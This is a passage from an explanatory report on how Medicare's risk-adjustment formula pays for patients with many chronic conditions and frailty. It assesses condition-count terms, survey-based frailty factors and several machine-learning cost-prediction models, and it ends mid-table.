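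The extra payment starts only when a person has several conditions. When CMS fitted a separate term for each number of conditions, starting at one, the terms for the lowest counts were negative, and the weights of individual diseases rose to compensate. With negative terms, recording one more disease could lower a person's score, which would break CMS's rule that providers must not lose money by reporting a diagnosis. CMS therefore set the terms for the lowest counts to zero until the first remaining term was positive and statistically significant. In 2018, the extra payment started at four to six conditions, depending on the population. Under V28, the current formula, it starts at five for everyone living in the community. Nursing home residents have a single term, for ten or more conditions.

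CMS set the upper limit of ten conditions by judgment. The statistics alone would have supported extending the terms to between 11 and 16 conditions for people in the community. But doing so lowered the weights of individual diseases by an average of 9 percent among people aged 65 and over without Medicaid, and one weight fell by more than half. CMS worried that payment would come to depend on how many diseases a person had, regardless of which ones. The clinicians it consulted also saw little point in distinguishing 10 serious conditions from 16.

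Each person receives only the term that matches their own count. In the version CMS proposed in 2018, the terms were worth these yearly amounts, at 2015 costs:

| Paid conditions | Aged 65 and over, no Medicaid | Under 65, full Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $112 | $328 |
| 5 | $403 | $740 |
| 6 | $824 | $1,827 |
| 7 | $1,274 | $2,866 |
| 8 | $2,267 | $4,440 |
| 9 | $2,642 | $5,658 |
| 10 or more | $5,311 | $10,772 |

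For people aged 65 and over without Medicaid, V28's condition-count terms add $520 for five conditions and $7,573 for ten or more, before the adjustments that turn a raw score into a payment.

### What the count is worth to one patient

Suppose the 77-year-old woman from the earlier example has chronic lung disease and an irregular heartbeat as well as diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. She now has five paid conditions and a raw score of 2.616, of which the count term contributes 0.050. With the 2026 adjustments and the same stand-in base rate as before, her plan receives:

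- With the count term: 2.616 ÷ 1.067 × 0.941 × $1,230.52 = $2,839 a month
- Without it: 2.566 ÷ 1.067 × 0.941 × $1,230.52 = $2,785 a month

The term adds about $54 a month, or $650 a year. For someone with ten or more conditions, it would add about $790 a month, or $9,480 a year.

This subtraction overstates what the woman's plan gains from the policy. A regression without count terms would give higher weights to many individual diseases, because it would have to predict the same total cost. Her five disease weights add up to 1.658, so if they were 3 percent higher, her plan would receive as much without the count term as with it. Plans receive no count payment for people with one to four conditions, but are still paid the lower disease weights for them. Count terms therefore move money toward people with many paid conditions, partly at the expense of people with a few.

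The terms hardly changed how well the formula explains individual costs. CMS fitted V23, which had no count terms, and V24, which had them, to data from the same years. The percentages of variance explained were:

| Population living in the community | V23 | V24 | V28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over, no Medicaid | 12.45 | 12.57 | 13.55 |
| 65 and over, partial Medicaid | 11.07 | 11.22 | 11.59 |
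| 65 and over, full Medicaid | 11.98 | 12.14 | 12.46 |
| Under 65, no Medicaid | 11.42 | 11.48 | 14.72 |
| Under 65, partial Medicaid | 9.81 | 9.86 | 15.89 |
| Under 65, full Medicaid | 13.10 | 13.17 | 18.89 |

The gain from V23 to V24 was at most 0.16 percentage points, and some of it came from three conditions that CMS added at the same time. V28 shows larger gains, but it also uses newer data and redrawn disease categories, so those gains cannot be attributed to the count terms.

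The count terms can be useful even if they change the formula's fit only slightly, because few people have enough conditions to receive a large payment. MedPAC's *Impact of changes in the 21st Century Cures Act to risk adjustment* (2020) tested the count terms without the three extra conditions. The terms improved predictions for people with many of the formula's conditions and for people with none. However, the formula still clearly underpaid for people with the highest spending in the previous year and overpaid for those with the lowest.

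### Adding diagnoses

Some commenters objected that count terms alone would not do what Congress wanted for patients with many chronic conditions. CMS responded by looking for chronic conditions that the formula left out. It mainly sought conditions that affected more than 30,000 people, cost more than average, and had predicted costs no higher than 90 percent of actual costs. It also considered some that were common among underpaid people with several illnesses. The candidates included:

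| Condition | People | Mean actual cost | Shortfall per person | Added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure ulcer, partial skin loss | 73,846 | $37,361 | $6,090 | Yes |
| Dementia with complications | 470,051 | $22,433 | $2,849 | Yes |
| Dementia without complications | 1,516,764 | $19,007 | $1,863 | Yes |
| Osteoarthritis of hip or knee | 2,988,229 | $14,282 | $2,385 | No |
| Spine and disc disorders | 4,604,072 | $14,461 | $1,923 | No |
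| Asthma | 1,220,110 | $11,343 | $1,236 | No |
| High blood pressure | 14,387,218 | $9,904 | $307 | No |

CMS rejected osteoarthritis, spine disorders and high blood pressure because they are so common that they were unlikely to predict costs different from the average. That reasoning is fair for high blood pressure, which about half the people in the data had, but poor for osteoarthritis, because three million people with it each cost $2,385 more than the formula predicted. A better reason to exclude osteoarthritis is that plans have discretion in coding it. Many older people have some wear in a knee, so a plan that was paid for the diagnosis could find it in a large share of its members.

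Before dementia was added to the formula, other weights included some of its cost. Among people aged 65 and over without Medicaid, dementia received a weight of 0.346, or $3,241 a year. The weight for psychosis other than schizophrenia fell from 0.520 to 0.392, the weight for Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases from 0.675 to 0.606, and the weight for women aged 85 to 89 from 0.679 to 0.642. Before the change, plans had therefore received about $347 a year too much for an 87-year-old woman without dementia.

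Without the three additions, the formula gave nursing home residents a count term of up to 0.245, or $2,295. Once dementia and the extra pressure ulcer category were included, no count term for residents was both positive and statistically significant. Some of the cost attributed to having many conditions may therefore have been the cost of particular conditions that the formula had omitted.

Another way to recover missing diagnoses is to use more than one year of claims. If no doctor codes a chronic illness in a given year, a formula that uses only that year's data treats the patient as not having it. The Cures Act allowed Medicare to use at least two years of diagnoses, and MedPAC built a two-year version of the formula. It predicted costs about as accurately as the one-year version but underpaid by more for people with high spending. MedPAC still favored it because it would narrow the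 gap in recorded illness between traditional Medicare and private plans.

### Disease pairs and separate formulas

CMS tests many pairs of diseases when it develops a version of the formula, and keeps those that make clinical sense and add significantly to cost. The extra cost of a pair can differ widely between populations. In the 2018 proposal, having both heart failure and kidney disease added $1,414 a year for a person aged 65 or over without Medicaid, but $3,784 for a person under 65 without Medicaid. Having both diabetes and heart failure added more for the older group ($1,115) than for the younger group ($215).

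The cost added by a single disease also differs between the populations. Cystic fibrosis added $4,749 a year for the older group and $25,001 for the younger one. A single formula for both would have to average these figures, and would heavily underpay for younger patients with the disease. Fitting a separate regression to each population is equivalent to letting every weight depend on a person's population.

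People in nursing homes cost $22,916 a year on average in 2019, compared with $10,718 for people in the community, but their diagnoses predict less well which of them will be expensive. In the 2018 proposal, a woman aged 75 to 79 started at $9,714 in a nursing home and $4,309 in the community, while heart failure added less in the nursing home. Expert clinicians also advised CMS to leave the combination of heart failure and irregular heartbeat out of the formula for nursing home residents.

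Before the formula was split by Medicaid status in 2017, it made the same adjustment for people with full and partial Medicaid benefits, although those with full benefits cost Medicare more. It therefore underpaid for people with full benefits and overpaid for those with partial benefits. MedPAC found that separate regressions eliminated both errors. Least squares always removes the average error for a group with its own regression, so this finding does not show that predictions improved for high-need patients within each group.

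Every split leaves fewer people for estimating each weight. The largest community group in the V28 data has 21.5 million people and the smallest about 700,000, which is enough for common diseases but not always for rare ones. Where the data are thin, CMS gives some categories the same weight. For people living with a transplanted kidney, who number only about 100,000 in the data, it takes most of the weights from the general formula and estimates only the added cost of the transplant, which depends on age, Medicaid status and the time since the operation. An auditor who finds a small, badly predicted group can likewise keep the existing weights and estimate only the group's added cost, without fitting a full regression.

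A person's choice of plan can also indicate illness. CMS ignores the diagnoses of people new to Medicare, but some plans admit only people with a listed chronic disease, and since 2011 CMS has paid these plans more for new members. In the 2018 proposal, the amount for a 65-year-old woman without Medicaid who had never qualified through disability was $4,871 in an ordinary plan and $9,461 in a chronic disease plan. The higher figure reflects the average illness of existing members, so it can still be far too low for a new member with several diseases.

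### Combining severity with the count

Medicare's count terms add the same amount for any set of conditions of a given size, even if some combinations raise costs more than others. Suppose 1,000 people have eight conditions each. For 100 of them, one condition is a severe illness that makes all the others harder to treat, and care costs $20,000 more per person than the sum of the separate weights. For the other 900, care costs exactly that sum. If the other weights stay the same, a count term for eight conditions would add the average extra cost, $2,000, to the payment for each person. Medicare would then overpay by $2,000 for each of the 900 and still underpay by $18,000 for each of the 100.

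The US individual insurance market addresses this problem in its concurrent formula, which moves money between insurers according to how sick their members are. The formula for adults used to add set amounts when a severe illness occurred together with certain other conditions. From the 2023 plan year, regulators replaced those amounts with terms based on how many conditions that count toward payment a person with a severe illness has, and added similar terms for transplant patients. They wanted to correct underprediction for people with the most conditions. In the example above, such a term would add $20,000 to the payment for each of the 100 and nothing for the rest.

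The two markets' results are not directly comparable. A concurrent formula uses complications from the same year as the costs it predicts, so a severe illness with eight other conditions may reflect a hospital stay that has already happened. In Medicare's prospective formula, the same combination would have to predict next year's costs. Medicare could easily test whether it does, because its claims data already contain every variable needed.

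### Paying for difficulty with daily activities

Claims do not record whether a person can bathe or dress without help, so CMS bases its frailty adjustment on surveys. CMS's *Advance Notice of Methodological Changes for Calendar Year (CY) 2027* (2026) describes the adjustment's two stages.

CMS first groups surveyed people in traditional Medicare by Medicaid status and by how many of the six daily activities they find difficult (none, one or two, three or four, five or six). It calculates each group's average unexplained cost (actual cost minus the formula's prediction) and divides it by the average cost of everyone surveyed to get the group's frailty factor. CMS then surveys the members of each eligible plan and averages the factors, weighted by the number of members in each group. It adds the resulting frailty score to the risk scores of members aged 55 and over who live in the community.

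Suppose, with invented figures, that the factors are −0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and that 40 percent of a plan's members have no difficulties and 20 percent fall into each of the other groups:

(0.40 × −0.05) + (0.20 × 0.10) + (0.20 × 0.20) + (0.20 × 0.30) = 0.10

At a base rate of $1,230.52, the plan receives an extra $123 a month for each of these members, whether they need no help or help with everything. The adjustment can make a plan with many frail members viable, but it does not ensure that the payment for each frail member covers the cost of their care.

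The negative factor for people without difficulties has drawn complaints, and one commenter asked CMS to set a floor. CMS refused in April 2026, explaining that a low or negative factor means the main formula already predicts enough, or too much, for that group. This reasoning is correct as long as the factors measure what the formula misses. With a floor, CMS would pay some plans twice for the same illness.

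### Why most plans do not receive it

The law requires CMS to account for frailty when it pays PACE organizations. It also allows an adjustment for certain plans that combine Medicare and Medicaid benefits, but only if their members are about as frail on average as those in PACE. One commenter asked CMS to consider letting these plans survey only members who need nursing-home-level care. CMS replied that the law refers to the average for the whole plan. A plan with a few very frail members among many healthy ones therefore gets no frailty adjustment for them.

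Extending the adjustment to every plan might not cost much in total. The factors come from the formula's errors, which roughly cancel out across the whole population, so a general adjustment would mostly move money from plans with few frail members to plans with many. But CMS would need reliable survey results from every plan, and people already dispute how reliable those results are.

Plans and PACE organizations told CMS that response rates are low, especially among people with dementia. In the invented plan, if members with five or six difficulties respond half as often as everyone else, they make up 11 percent of responses instead of 20 percent. This lowers the frailty score from 0.10 to 0.078, and the plan loses about $27 per member per month. Random sampling error with 400 responses would typically change the payment by only about $8. Surveying more people would reduce the sampling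 error but not the $27 loss.

PACE organizations asked CMS to let their staff offer members with complex conditions help with the survey. CMS declined because it wants to collect answers the same way everywhere, though members may ask for someone to answer for them. Collecting answers the same way makes plans comparable only if the same kinds of people fail to answer in each plan, and a plan with many dementia patients would still be at a disadvantage.

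The factors can be unstable. For 2027, CMS proposed new ones based on a 2023 survey and had to override several estimates. Some factors for people with partial Medicaid benefits came out negative, so CMS gave that group the same factors as people without Medicaid. Among people with full Medicaid benefits, the estimates did not rise steadily with the number of difficulties, so CMS merged the two highest groups. CMS then kept the older factors because they belong to V28, a formula it had decided not to update. PACE scores for 2027 will be based half on V28 and its factors and half on the 2017 versions of both.

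### Self-reported health and social data

Payers could add other survey answers to the formula in the same way. Self-reported health is a good candidate because even the detailed Dutch formula underpays for people who report poor health. Before collecting such answers from everyone, a payer can test them as CMS tests frailty, by linking an existing survey to claims and checking whether the answers predict the formula's errors. This test costs little, and the average error for each answer shows how much the formula overpays or underpays for the people who gave it.

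Social data are sometimes cheaper to collect. CMS already records who has Medicaid, an indirect measure of low income, so using it requires no survey. The gain from adding social data may barely show up in R-squared, as in the earlier Dutch test of socioeconomic variables. The sign of each social variable's weight also needs to be checked. People with full Medicaid benefits cost Medicare more than others, so including Medicaid status raises the payments for their care. The same regression could lower payments for a group that has lower costs because it has trouble getting care, as in the earlier example of race.

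Using survey answers to set payments for individuals would cost far more than the current use of plan averages. Every year, CMS would need new answers from more than 30 million Medicare Advantage members, or a rule for those who do not reply. Giving nonrespondents the average score would underpay for people with dementia, who are among the least likely to answer.

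## Changing the learning model

Instead of adding variables to a regression, developers can keep the same claims data and replace the regression with a machine learning model, which can find patterns such as costly combinations of diseases without anyone specifying them in advance. This helps only when the regression formula is too simple, because no model can recover information missing from the claims. The switch also loses the least squares guarantee that errors cancel out within every group that has its own weight in the regression, so developers must check each group's average error.

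Few developers report errors by level of need, but Morid and Sheng did so in a study published in *Information Systems Research* in December 2025. They tested a neural network on about 111,000 Medicare patients in Utah and 134,000 in California and reported its errors at six need levels. The top three levels (major complex illness, frailty and disability) count as high-need. The study's main measure, MAPE, is the average size of each person's error as a share of that person's actual cost. The network lowered MAPE at every level, but the study does not show whether payments based on its predictions would cover high-need patients' average costs.

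### How the four-channel model works

The model takes one year of a patient's claims and predicts the total paid for their care in the next year. Earlier networks usually put all the codes from a day, week or month into a single stream. Morid and Sheng object that this can mix codes from unrelated visits on the same day. Their model therefore processes diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs in four separate channels and combines them only at the end.

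Suppose the invented 77-year-old woman sees a heart specialist and a kidney specialist on the same day, and her claims list three diagnoses, two procedures and two drugs. The model would process the day as follows:

1. It sends each type of code to its own channel, and the day's medical and pharmacy costs to the fourth.
2. In each code channel, it converts the day's codes into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for days with similar codes. The method, Doc2Vec, comes from language processing, where it learns an embedding for a paragraph from the words in it, whatever their order. Here a day is a paragraph and a code is a word.
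3. It adds the time since the previous claims in that channel.
4. A recurrent network goes through the year's claim days in order and updates a running summary after each one. A second network goes through them backward, and the model joins the two summaries for each day.
5. An attention layer gives each day a weight and averages the summaries.
6. The model places the results of the four channels side by side, and a linear formula converts them into a dollar prediction.

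The order-free embedding suits claims, which do not record the sequence of events within a day. The weights in step 5 depend on a score, s, that the network learns to give each day:

weight of day i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over all the days

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A day when a doctor changes the treatment can therefore count for more than several routine visits.

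Morid and Sheng use a rheumatoid arthritis patient to show how separate channels can help. The patient moved to a second-line drug on a day with eight providers, and their costs rose by about 85 percent the next year. Morid and Sheng cite average yearly drug costs of $717 for first-line treatment and $35,896 for second-line. A single-channel network gave the new drug little weight, while the four-channel network picked it out. Because this is one selected patient, the example doesn't establish how often separate channels help.

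The final step is less clear. As written, its equation sums four parts, one from each channel, so the model could not add anything extra when a certain drug and a certain diagnosis cost more together than separately. Elsewhere, Morid and Sheng mention a recurrent layer in the final stage and say that attention links the channels, which would allow such combinations. Anyone reusing the model would first need to find out which version produced the results.

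To see which parts matter, they removed them one at a time. All four versions below include attention.

| Version | Overall MAPE, Utah |
|---|---|
| One channel, embeddings learned along with the rest of the network | 62.6 |
| One channel, Doc2Vec embeddings | 60.8 |
| Four channels, embeddings learned along with the rest of the network | 52.1 |
| Four channels, Doc2Vec embeddings | 46.8 |

Separate channels account for most of the gain. The best version's error rises from 46.8 to 49.2 percent without attention, to 50.6 percent if the model groups claims by week, and to 55.2 percent if it groups them by month. Giving every code its own channel raises the error to 75.7 percent because most codes are too rare. Learning the embeddings beforehand also cuts the number of values the network must fit from 6.9 million to 0.9 million, which matters in a sample of 111,000 people.

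Among the older methods tested, linear regression had a MAPE of 89.3 percent and tree-based models had between 83 and 86 percent. RETAIN, a network designed for hospital records, came closest to the new model, at 59.4 percent. If the new model's settings were tuned for low MAPE, these comparisons somewhat overstate its advantage, because least squares regression estimates the mean, while predictions well below the mean give a lower MAPE when costs are skewed. The study does not compare the new model with Medicare's own formula, so it cannot show how much the model would improve on current payments.

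### Errors at each level of need

The Utah columns below compare the four-channel model with the weaker single-channel version, as Morid and Sheng do in their main results. In the California columns, both models use Doc2Vec and attention, so they differ only in the number of channels.

| Need level | Utah, one channel | Utah, four channels | Reduction | California, one channel | California, four channels | Reduction |
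|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively healthy | 31.3 | 28.9 | 8% | 20.3 | 14.8 | 27% |
| Simple chronic | 37.4 | 30.5 | 18% | 31.5 | 22.1 | 30% |
| Minor complex | 49.9 | 38.5 | 23% | 39.4 | 24.2 | 39% |
| Major complex | 70.4 | 47.3 | 33% | 58.1 | 37.2 | 36% |
| Frail elderly | 93.2 | 67.4 | 28% | 77.6 | 54.4 | 30% |
| Disabled | 116.9 | 88.7 | 24% | 100.5 | 72.1 | 28% |

The study's ablation table, which shows the effect of removing one part of the model at a time, gives different Utah figures for the same four-channel model, such as 87.5 percent for the disabled group and 46.9 percent for the major complex group. The differences are at most 1.2 points.

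Morid and Sheng attribute both the larger errors and the larger gains for high-need patients to tangled claims. Relatively healthy patients average 1.75 providers on a day with claims, and disabled patients average 7.84. In Utah, the proportional gain peaks in the major complex group, which averages 4.69 providers a day, and in California it peaks one level lower. If tangled claims were the whole explanation, the gain should peak in the disabled group. Separate channels evidently help, but something else limits the gain for frail and disabled patients, perhaps the unpredictable events common among them.

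### Whether the gap between groups narrowed

In Utah, the gap in error between the disabled and healthy groups shrinks from 85.6 to 59.8 percentage points. The ratio of the disabled group's error to the healthy group's also falls, from 3.7 to 3.1. When both models use Doc2Vec, the ratio falls similarly, from 3.7 to 3.0.

The California sample does not confirm the proportional improvement. Going from one channel to four shrinks the gap there from 80.2 to 57.3 points, but errors fall by about 27 percent for the healthy and about 28 percent for the disabled. The disabled group's error is 4.95 times the healthy group's with one channel and 4.87 times with four. Any model that cut everyone's error by the same percentage would narrow the gap in points, because an equal percentage cut removes more points from a larger error.

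Morid and Sheng conclude that bias falls more for high-need patients than for others. In percentage points, MAPE does fall more for high-need patients in both states. In proportional terms, it falls clearly more for the disabled group than for the healthy group only in Utah. The largest proportional reductions in California are in the minor and major complex groups, but minor complex patients do not count as high-need.

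A high MAPE is also not evidence of underpayment. An underprediction can be off by at most 100 percent of the actual cost, so the disabled group's average of 116.9 percent must include some predictions that were far too high. MAPE also favors predictions that are too low, so it can fall even when payments cover less of a group's costs. If MAPE falls for disabled patients, payments could therefore have become fairer, stayed the same or gotten worse.

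### What the errors amount to in dollars

Morid and Sheng also add up the errors in dollars for the Utah patients:

| | One channel | Four channels |
|---|---|---|
| Total overpayment | $644 million | $538 million |
| Total underpayment | $686 million | $553 million |
| Sum of the two | $1,330 million | $1,091 million |
| Overpayment minus underpayment | −$42 million | −$15 million |

They report reductions of 16.4 percent in overpayment, 19.3 percent in underpayment and 23 percent in prediction error, but the baselines differ. The 23 percent is the fall in MAPE from 60.8 to 46.8 relative to the single-channel model with Doc2Vec. The dollar reductions are relative to the weaker single-channel model without Doc2Vec, so part of them comes from the better embeddings.

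The researchers call the third row "net pay", although it is a sum of absolute errors. The last row is the true net figure, which they do not report. The totals appear to cover all 111,553 observations in the Utah sample, because if they covered only the fifth set aside for testing, the average error would be about $49,000 per person, more than the $31,000 reported for disabled patients, the costliest group. If the totals do cover the full sample, the average underpayment falls from about $377 to $134 per person.

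That is a real improvement in the overall average, but the average doesn't measure errors for individual groups. The same shortfall of $15 million would arise if the model underpaid by $2,000 for each of the 49,083 high-need patients and overpaid by about $1,331 for each of the other 62,470. Insurers would then have a reason to avoid high-need patients.

In Utah, the average dollar error for disabled patients, the group with the greatest need, falls from about $36,000 to $31,000. This $5,000 reduction is more than twice the average for the whole sample, about $2,100. But even there, the error falls by a smaller percentage for disabled patients (about 14 percent) than for the whole sample (18 percent).

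Morid and Sheng already have the data needed to settle this question by calculating net compensation at each need level. The Utah sample includes about 10,000 disabled patients. If their individual errors had a standard deviation of $40,000, chance would typically move the group's average by only about $400. A shortfall as large as the $2,408 per person that CMS found under V28 for people with ten or more chronic conditions would be easy to detect.

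### How far the test resembles a payer's task

The Utah sample includes only people with at least two claims a year. This rule suits MAPE, which is undefined for people with no costs, but a payer cannot know in January who will have two claims by December. If the rule applies to every year from 2015 to 2018, it also removes people who died before 2018. Deaths are more common among high-need patients, and the last months of life can be expensive, so high-need patients' costs may be easier to predict in this sample than in a real plan.

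The model also uses past costs, which improve its predictions but can reward an insurer for spending more. It leaves out age and sex, which Medicare's formula includes for everyone. Morid and Sheng left them out to isolate the effect of separate channels and suggest adding such traits in later work. Until someone does, the errors could differ by age or sex within a need level without anyone noticing.

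The researchers used claims from 2015, 2016 and 2017 to predict costs in 2016, 2017 and 2018. They randomly assigned 60 percent of the data to training, 20 percent to choosing settings and 20 percent to testing, and repeated this twenty times. They do not say whether they kept each patient's years together. If they did not, the model could have been trained on a woman's 2016 costs and tested on her 2017 costs. Its prediction for her might then depend partly on details specific to her rather than on patterns that apply to other people. This would probably improve test results most for patients with rare combinations of codes, many of whom are high-need.

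The study has 111,553 observations, about one for each patient. If every patient had contributed all three pairs of years, there would be about 333,000. This suggests that the same patients did not appear in both the training and test data, but splitting the data by patient would remove the remaining doubt. Testing on a later year than the training data would be better still, because payers set payments for future years.

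### Grouping patients without need categories

The index that Morid and Sheng offer as a substitute for need levels is called ProfileEntropy. It measures how many codes a patient's claims contain and how evenly these fall across diagnoses, procedures and drugs. For a day with N codes:

Entropy of the day = −N × (p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of the three types of code. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the calculation adds one code of each type, so each share is (codes of that type + 1) ÷ (N + 3). ProfileEntropy is the average over all the patient's days with claims. The study's worked examples use base-10 logarithms and show the results with a minus sign, although the formula gives positive numbers.

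On the day the 77-year-old had three diagnoses, two procedures and two drugs, the shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the entropy is 7 × 0.473 = 3.31. A simple visit with one diagnosis and one procedure has an entropy of 0.92. If these were her only two days with claims, her ProfileEntropy would be 2.11. To compare patients, the researchers rescale the index to run from 0 to 1. The average rescaled index rises steadily with need, from 0.09 for relatively healthy patients to 0.52 for disabled patients.

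They suggest that a payer that knows roughly what share of its members are high-need can use that share of members, chosen by highest entropy, as a stand-in for the high-need group. Otherwise, the payer can divide its members into fifths by entropy. In Utah, the four-channel model reduced MAPE from 39.1 to 32.3 percent in the fifth with the lowest entropy and from 94.2 to 66.6 percent in the fifth with the highest.

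The index is quick to compute, but it doesn't account for what the codes mean. Four diagnoses, four procedures and four drugs score 5.73 whether the patient has cancer or several minor complaints. Twelve diagnoses alone score only 2.53, however serious they are. Because the index averages over days with claims, it also gives a low score to a seriously ill person whose visits each produce only a few codes. An auditor who relied on it could miss such patients.

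The evidence that entropy can replace need levels also has a problem. Morid and Sheng compare the 49,083 high-need patients with an equally large "high entropy" group. If they chose the patients with the highest entropy for the second group, no other group of that size could have a higher average. Yet average entropy is 0.41 in the high-need group and 0.36 in the high-entropy group, and the weekly and monthly versions show the same reversal. Either they formed the group in some other way or the table contains an error. They also do not report how many patients belong to both groups, which would be the most direct check.

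The single-channel model with attention but without Doc2Vec has an overall error of 62.6 percent in the analysis by need level and 59.2 percent in the analysis by entropy, although grouping patients differently should not change the overall error. ProfileEntropy may still be useful for a first look at where a model's errors are concentrated, but an audit should use groups with a clinical definition.

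### A tree-based model with Medicare's own inputs

Shenfeld and colleagues compare their model, Franklin, directly with Medicare's formula, which the Utah study does not do. Like V28, Franklin uses only age, sex and diagnosis codes. They randomly split 4.2 million people aged 65 and over in traditional Medicare into training and test groups, and used diagnoses from 2018 and costs from 2019.

Franklin learns an embedding for each diagnosis code from the codes that tend to appear with it. It then groups the codes into 250 overlapping clusters, which replace Medicare's condition categories. One cluster contains five obesity codes, and another contains 12 codes related to abdominal pain. A person's score on a cluster depends on whichever of their codes is closest to its center, so several similar codes count little more than one. Finally, a method called XGBoost predicts the logarithm of cost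 by building a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers convert the prediction back to dollars.

Franklin's advantage over V28 depends heavily on the measure. Franklin explains 44 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost, compared with 15 percent for V28. In dollars, it explains 12.1 percent, compared with 11.0 percent, and its mean absolute error is only slightly lower, at $7,223 compared with $7,409. The logarithm gives a lot of weight to differences between people with low costs, so these figures suggest that most of the gain is among healthier people.

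The results by number of paid conditions support the same conclusion. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the model ranked everyone correctly by cost and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

| Paid conditions | Share of people | V28 | Franklin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| One | 27% | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Two or more | 27% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

V28 can distinguish people with no paid condition only by age and sex, so almost any use of their other diagnoses would improve on it. Among people with two or more paid conditions, the gain is much smaller. Franklin also reduces the spread of actual costs among people with similar predictions. In the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, the middle half of actual costs span $437, compared with $1,881 under V28. In the highest tenth, they span $21,721, compared with $22,131, a difference that could be due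 to chance. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that hospital admissions drive many high costs and that diagnoses, age and sex cannot predict who will be admitted.

The study reports predictive ratios only by decile of predicted cost, a test any model can pass after calibration. It does not report whether Franklin closes the shortfall for people with ten or more chronic conditions, and its top category groups people with two paid conditions with people who have ten. The study also excludes people with Medicaid and people with kidney failure. The main analysis excludes everyone who died, but a second analysis that included them gave consistent results.

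More accurate forecasts of spending can also lower payments for people who get less care. Franklin places 15.8 percent of Black beneficiaries and 22.9 percent of Hispanic beneficiaries in the tenth with the lowest predicted costs, while V28 places 10.1 and 12.2 percent there. Franklin's figures are closer to the actual shares in the lowest-cost tenth, which were 16.0 and 23.1 percent. But Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that minority patients tend to have lower spending at the same level of clinical risk, and they ask for a fuller study of fairness before anyone adopts the model.

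According to Penn LDI's *Medicaid Risk Contracts In The New ACO LEAD Model*, Franklin's developers are building the software that CMS would need to use it. Adoption would first require a policy decision, because an additional diagnosis can lower a prediction in Franklin, whereas CMS designs its formula so that reporting a diagnosis never reduces payment.

### Models trained on hundreds of millions of records

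The largest recent models borrow the design of language models. *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReClaim, a transformer, or a network that predicts the next item in a sequence by weighing all the earlier ones. It is a foundation model, meaning that one round of general training prepares it for many tasks. It was trained on 43.8 billion medical events from MarketScan, a US claims database that covers more than 200 million people with employer insurance, Medicare or Medicaid. The largest version has 1.7 billion parameters, about 1,800 times as many as the four-channel network.

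ReClaim represents a patient's history as a sequence of codes, time gaps and costs. It rounds each month's total cost for each type of claim to one significant digit, so $2,400 becomes $2,000 and $14,900 becomes $10,000. To forecast next year's cost, it generates 20 possible continuations of the patient's history and combines their costs.

Ma and colleagues compare it with LightGBM, a tree-based method similar to XGBoost. They use two test periods. The second covers costs from 2023 onward, after the training data end, which addresses a weakness of the Utah study.

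| | LightGBM | ReClaim |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared, costs through 2022 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Mean absolute error, costs through 2022 | $5,871 | $4,982 |
| R-squared, costs from 2023 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Mean absolute error, costs from 2023 | $7,881 | $7,293 |

Part of the difference may come from the data rather than the method. ReClaim was trained on records from 118 million people, and LightGBM on records from 5 million. ReClaim also had procedure codes and the timing of events, while LightGBM had counts of diagnoses and drugs, demographic traits and the previous year's cost. The figures also can't be compared with the R-squared of Medicare's V28 model, which doesn't use past costs and covers a different population.

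The study defines "high-need, high-cost" patients as those who cost more than $30,000 in the year being predicted, about the top 5 percent. Because this definition is based only on cost, it includes both people with lasting complex illness and people who had a single expensive year. From 2023 onward, ReClaim identified 45.5 percent of these patients in advance, compared with 37.6 percent for LightGBM.

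Ma and colleagues break down the cost results by payer and type of claim. Gains were larger in Medicaid than in commercial or Medicare supplemental insurance. The model predicted pharmacy costs best and inpatient costs worst, which fits the explanation that Shenfeld's team gives for their own results in the highest tenth. Ma and colleagues report no cost results by number of conditions, frailty or disability, and no group averages of predicted minus actual cost.

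Generating possible futures also adds random error to each payment. If a high-need patient's simulated yearly costs have a standard deviation of $30,000 and the prediction is the average of 20 simulations, chance alone would typically move the prediction by about $6,700 ($30,000 ÷ √20). Payments for two patients with identical records could therefore differ by thousands of dollars. These errors average out in a large plan but not in a small practice. Generating 2,000 futures would reduce the typical error to about $670 but require a hundred times as much computation.

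ReClaim and the four-channel model also differ in which time interval worked best. Morid and Sheng predicted costs best from daily data. Ma and colleagues found that monthly data worked best for predicting new diseases, because the exact dates in claims are often unreliable. Ma and colleagues did not run this comparison for costs, so the findings do not contradict each other, but a developer cannot assume that finer data are better for every task.

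Larger models are not always better. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) compares five sizes of transformer, from 2.2 million to 101 million parameters, trained on claims from 519 hospitals. The best size varied by task, but the tasks were predicting new diseases and new medications, so the study offers no direct evidence on cost prediction.

### What other cost models report

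Researchers disagree about whether deep learning outperforms tree-based methods. Shenfeld and colleagues see little evidence that it does on claims data. Morid and Sheng's results and those for ReClaim suggest that it does, but in both cases the neural networks had more detailed inputs than most of the tree-based models they beat. A fair test would give both methods the same people, codes and timing information.

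Penalized regression, which pulls weights toward zero, is a much simpler change that may also help. *Exploring the use of machine learning for risk adjustment* (Kan, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2019) compared it with ordinary least squares for older adults and found that it predicted costs better. One version, the lasso, which can drop variables entirely, had the best ratios of predicted to actual cost at both low and high levels of predicted risk. This somewhat eases the concern that such methods lead to underpayment for rare illnesses, though people with high predicted costs are only some of those with high need.

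Other recent studies address different questions. *Impact of multimorbidity on healthcare costs in patients with type 2 diabetes* compares linear regression with four machine learning methods on Chinese insurance claims. Since everyone in the sample has diabetes, the study cannot show whether errors are larger for sick people than for healthy ones. *Nursing Process Data for Health Care Cost Prediction Using Machine Learning* adds nursing records, so any gain could come from the new information or from the method. *Neural Marked Point Processes for Health Insurance Claims* (2026) checks whether the amounts of individual medical events follow the right distribution in US survey data. A model can pass that check and still predict too few events for high-need patients, which would make their predicted yearly totals too low.

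The main cost models differ in which groups they report and how:

| Study | Method | Groups with separate results | Average over- or underpayment by group |
|---|---|---|---|
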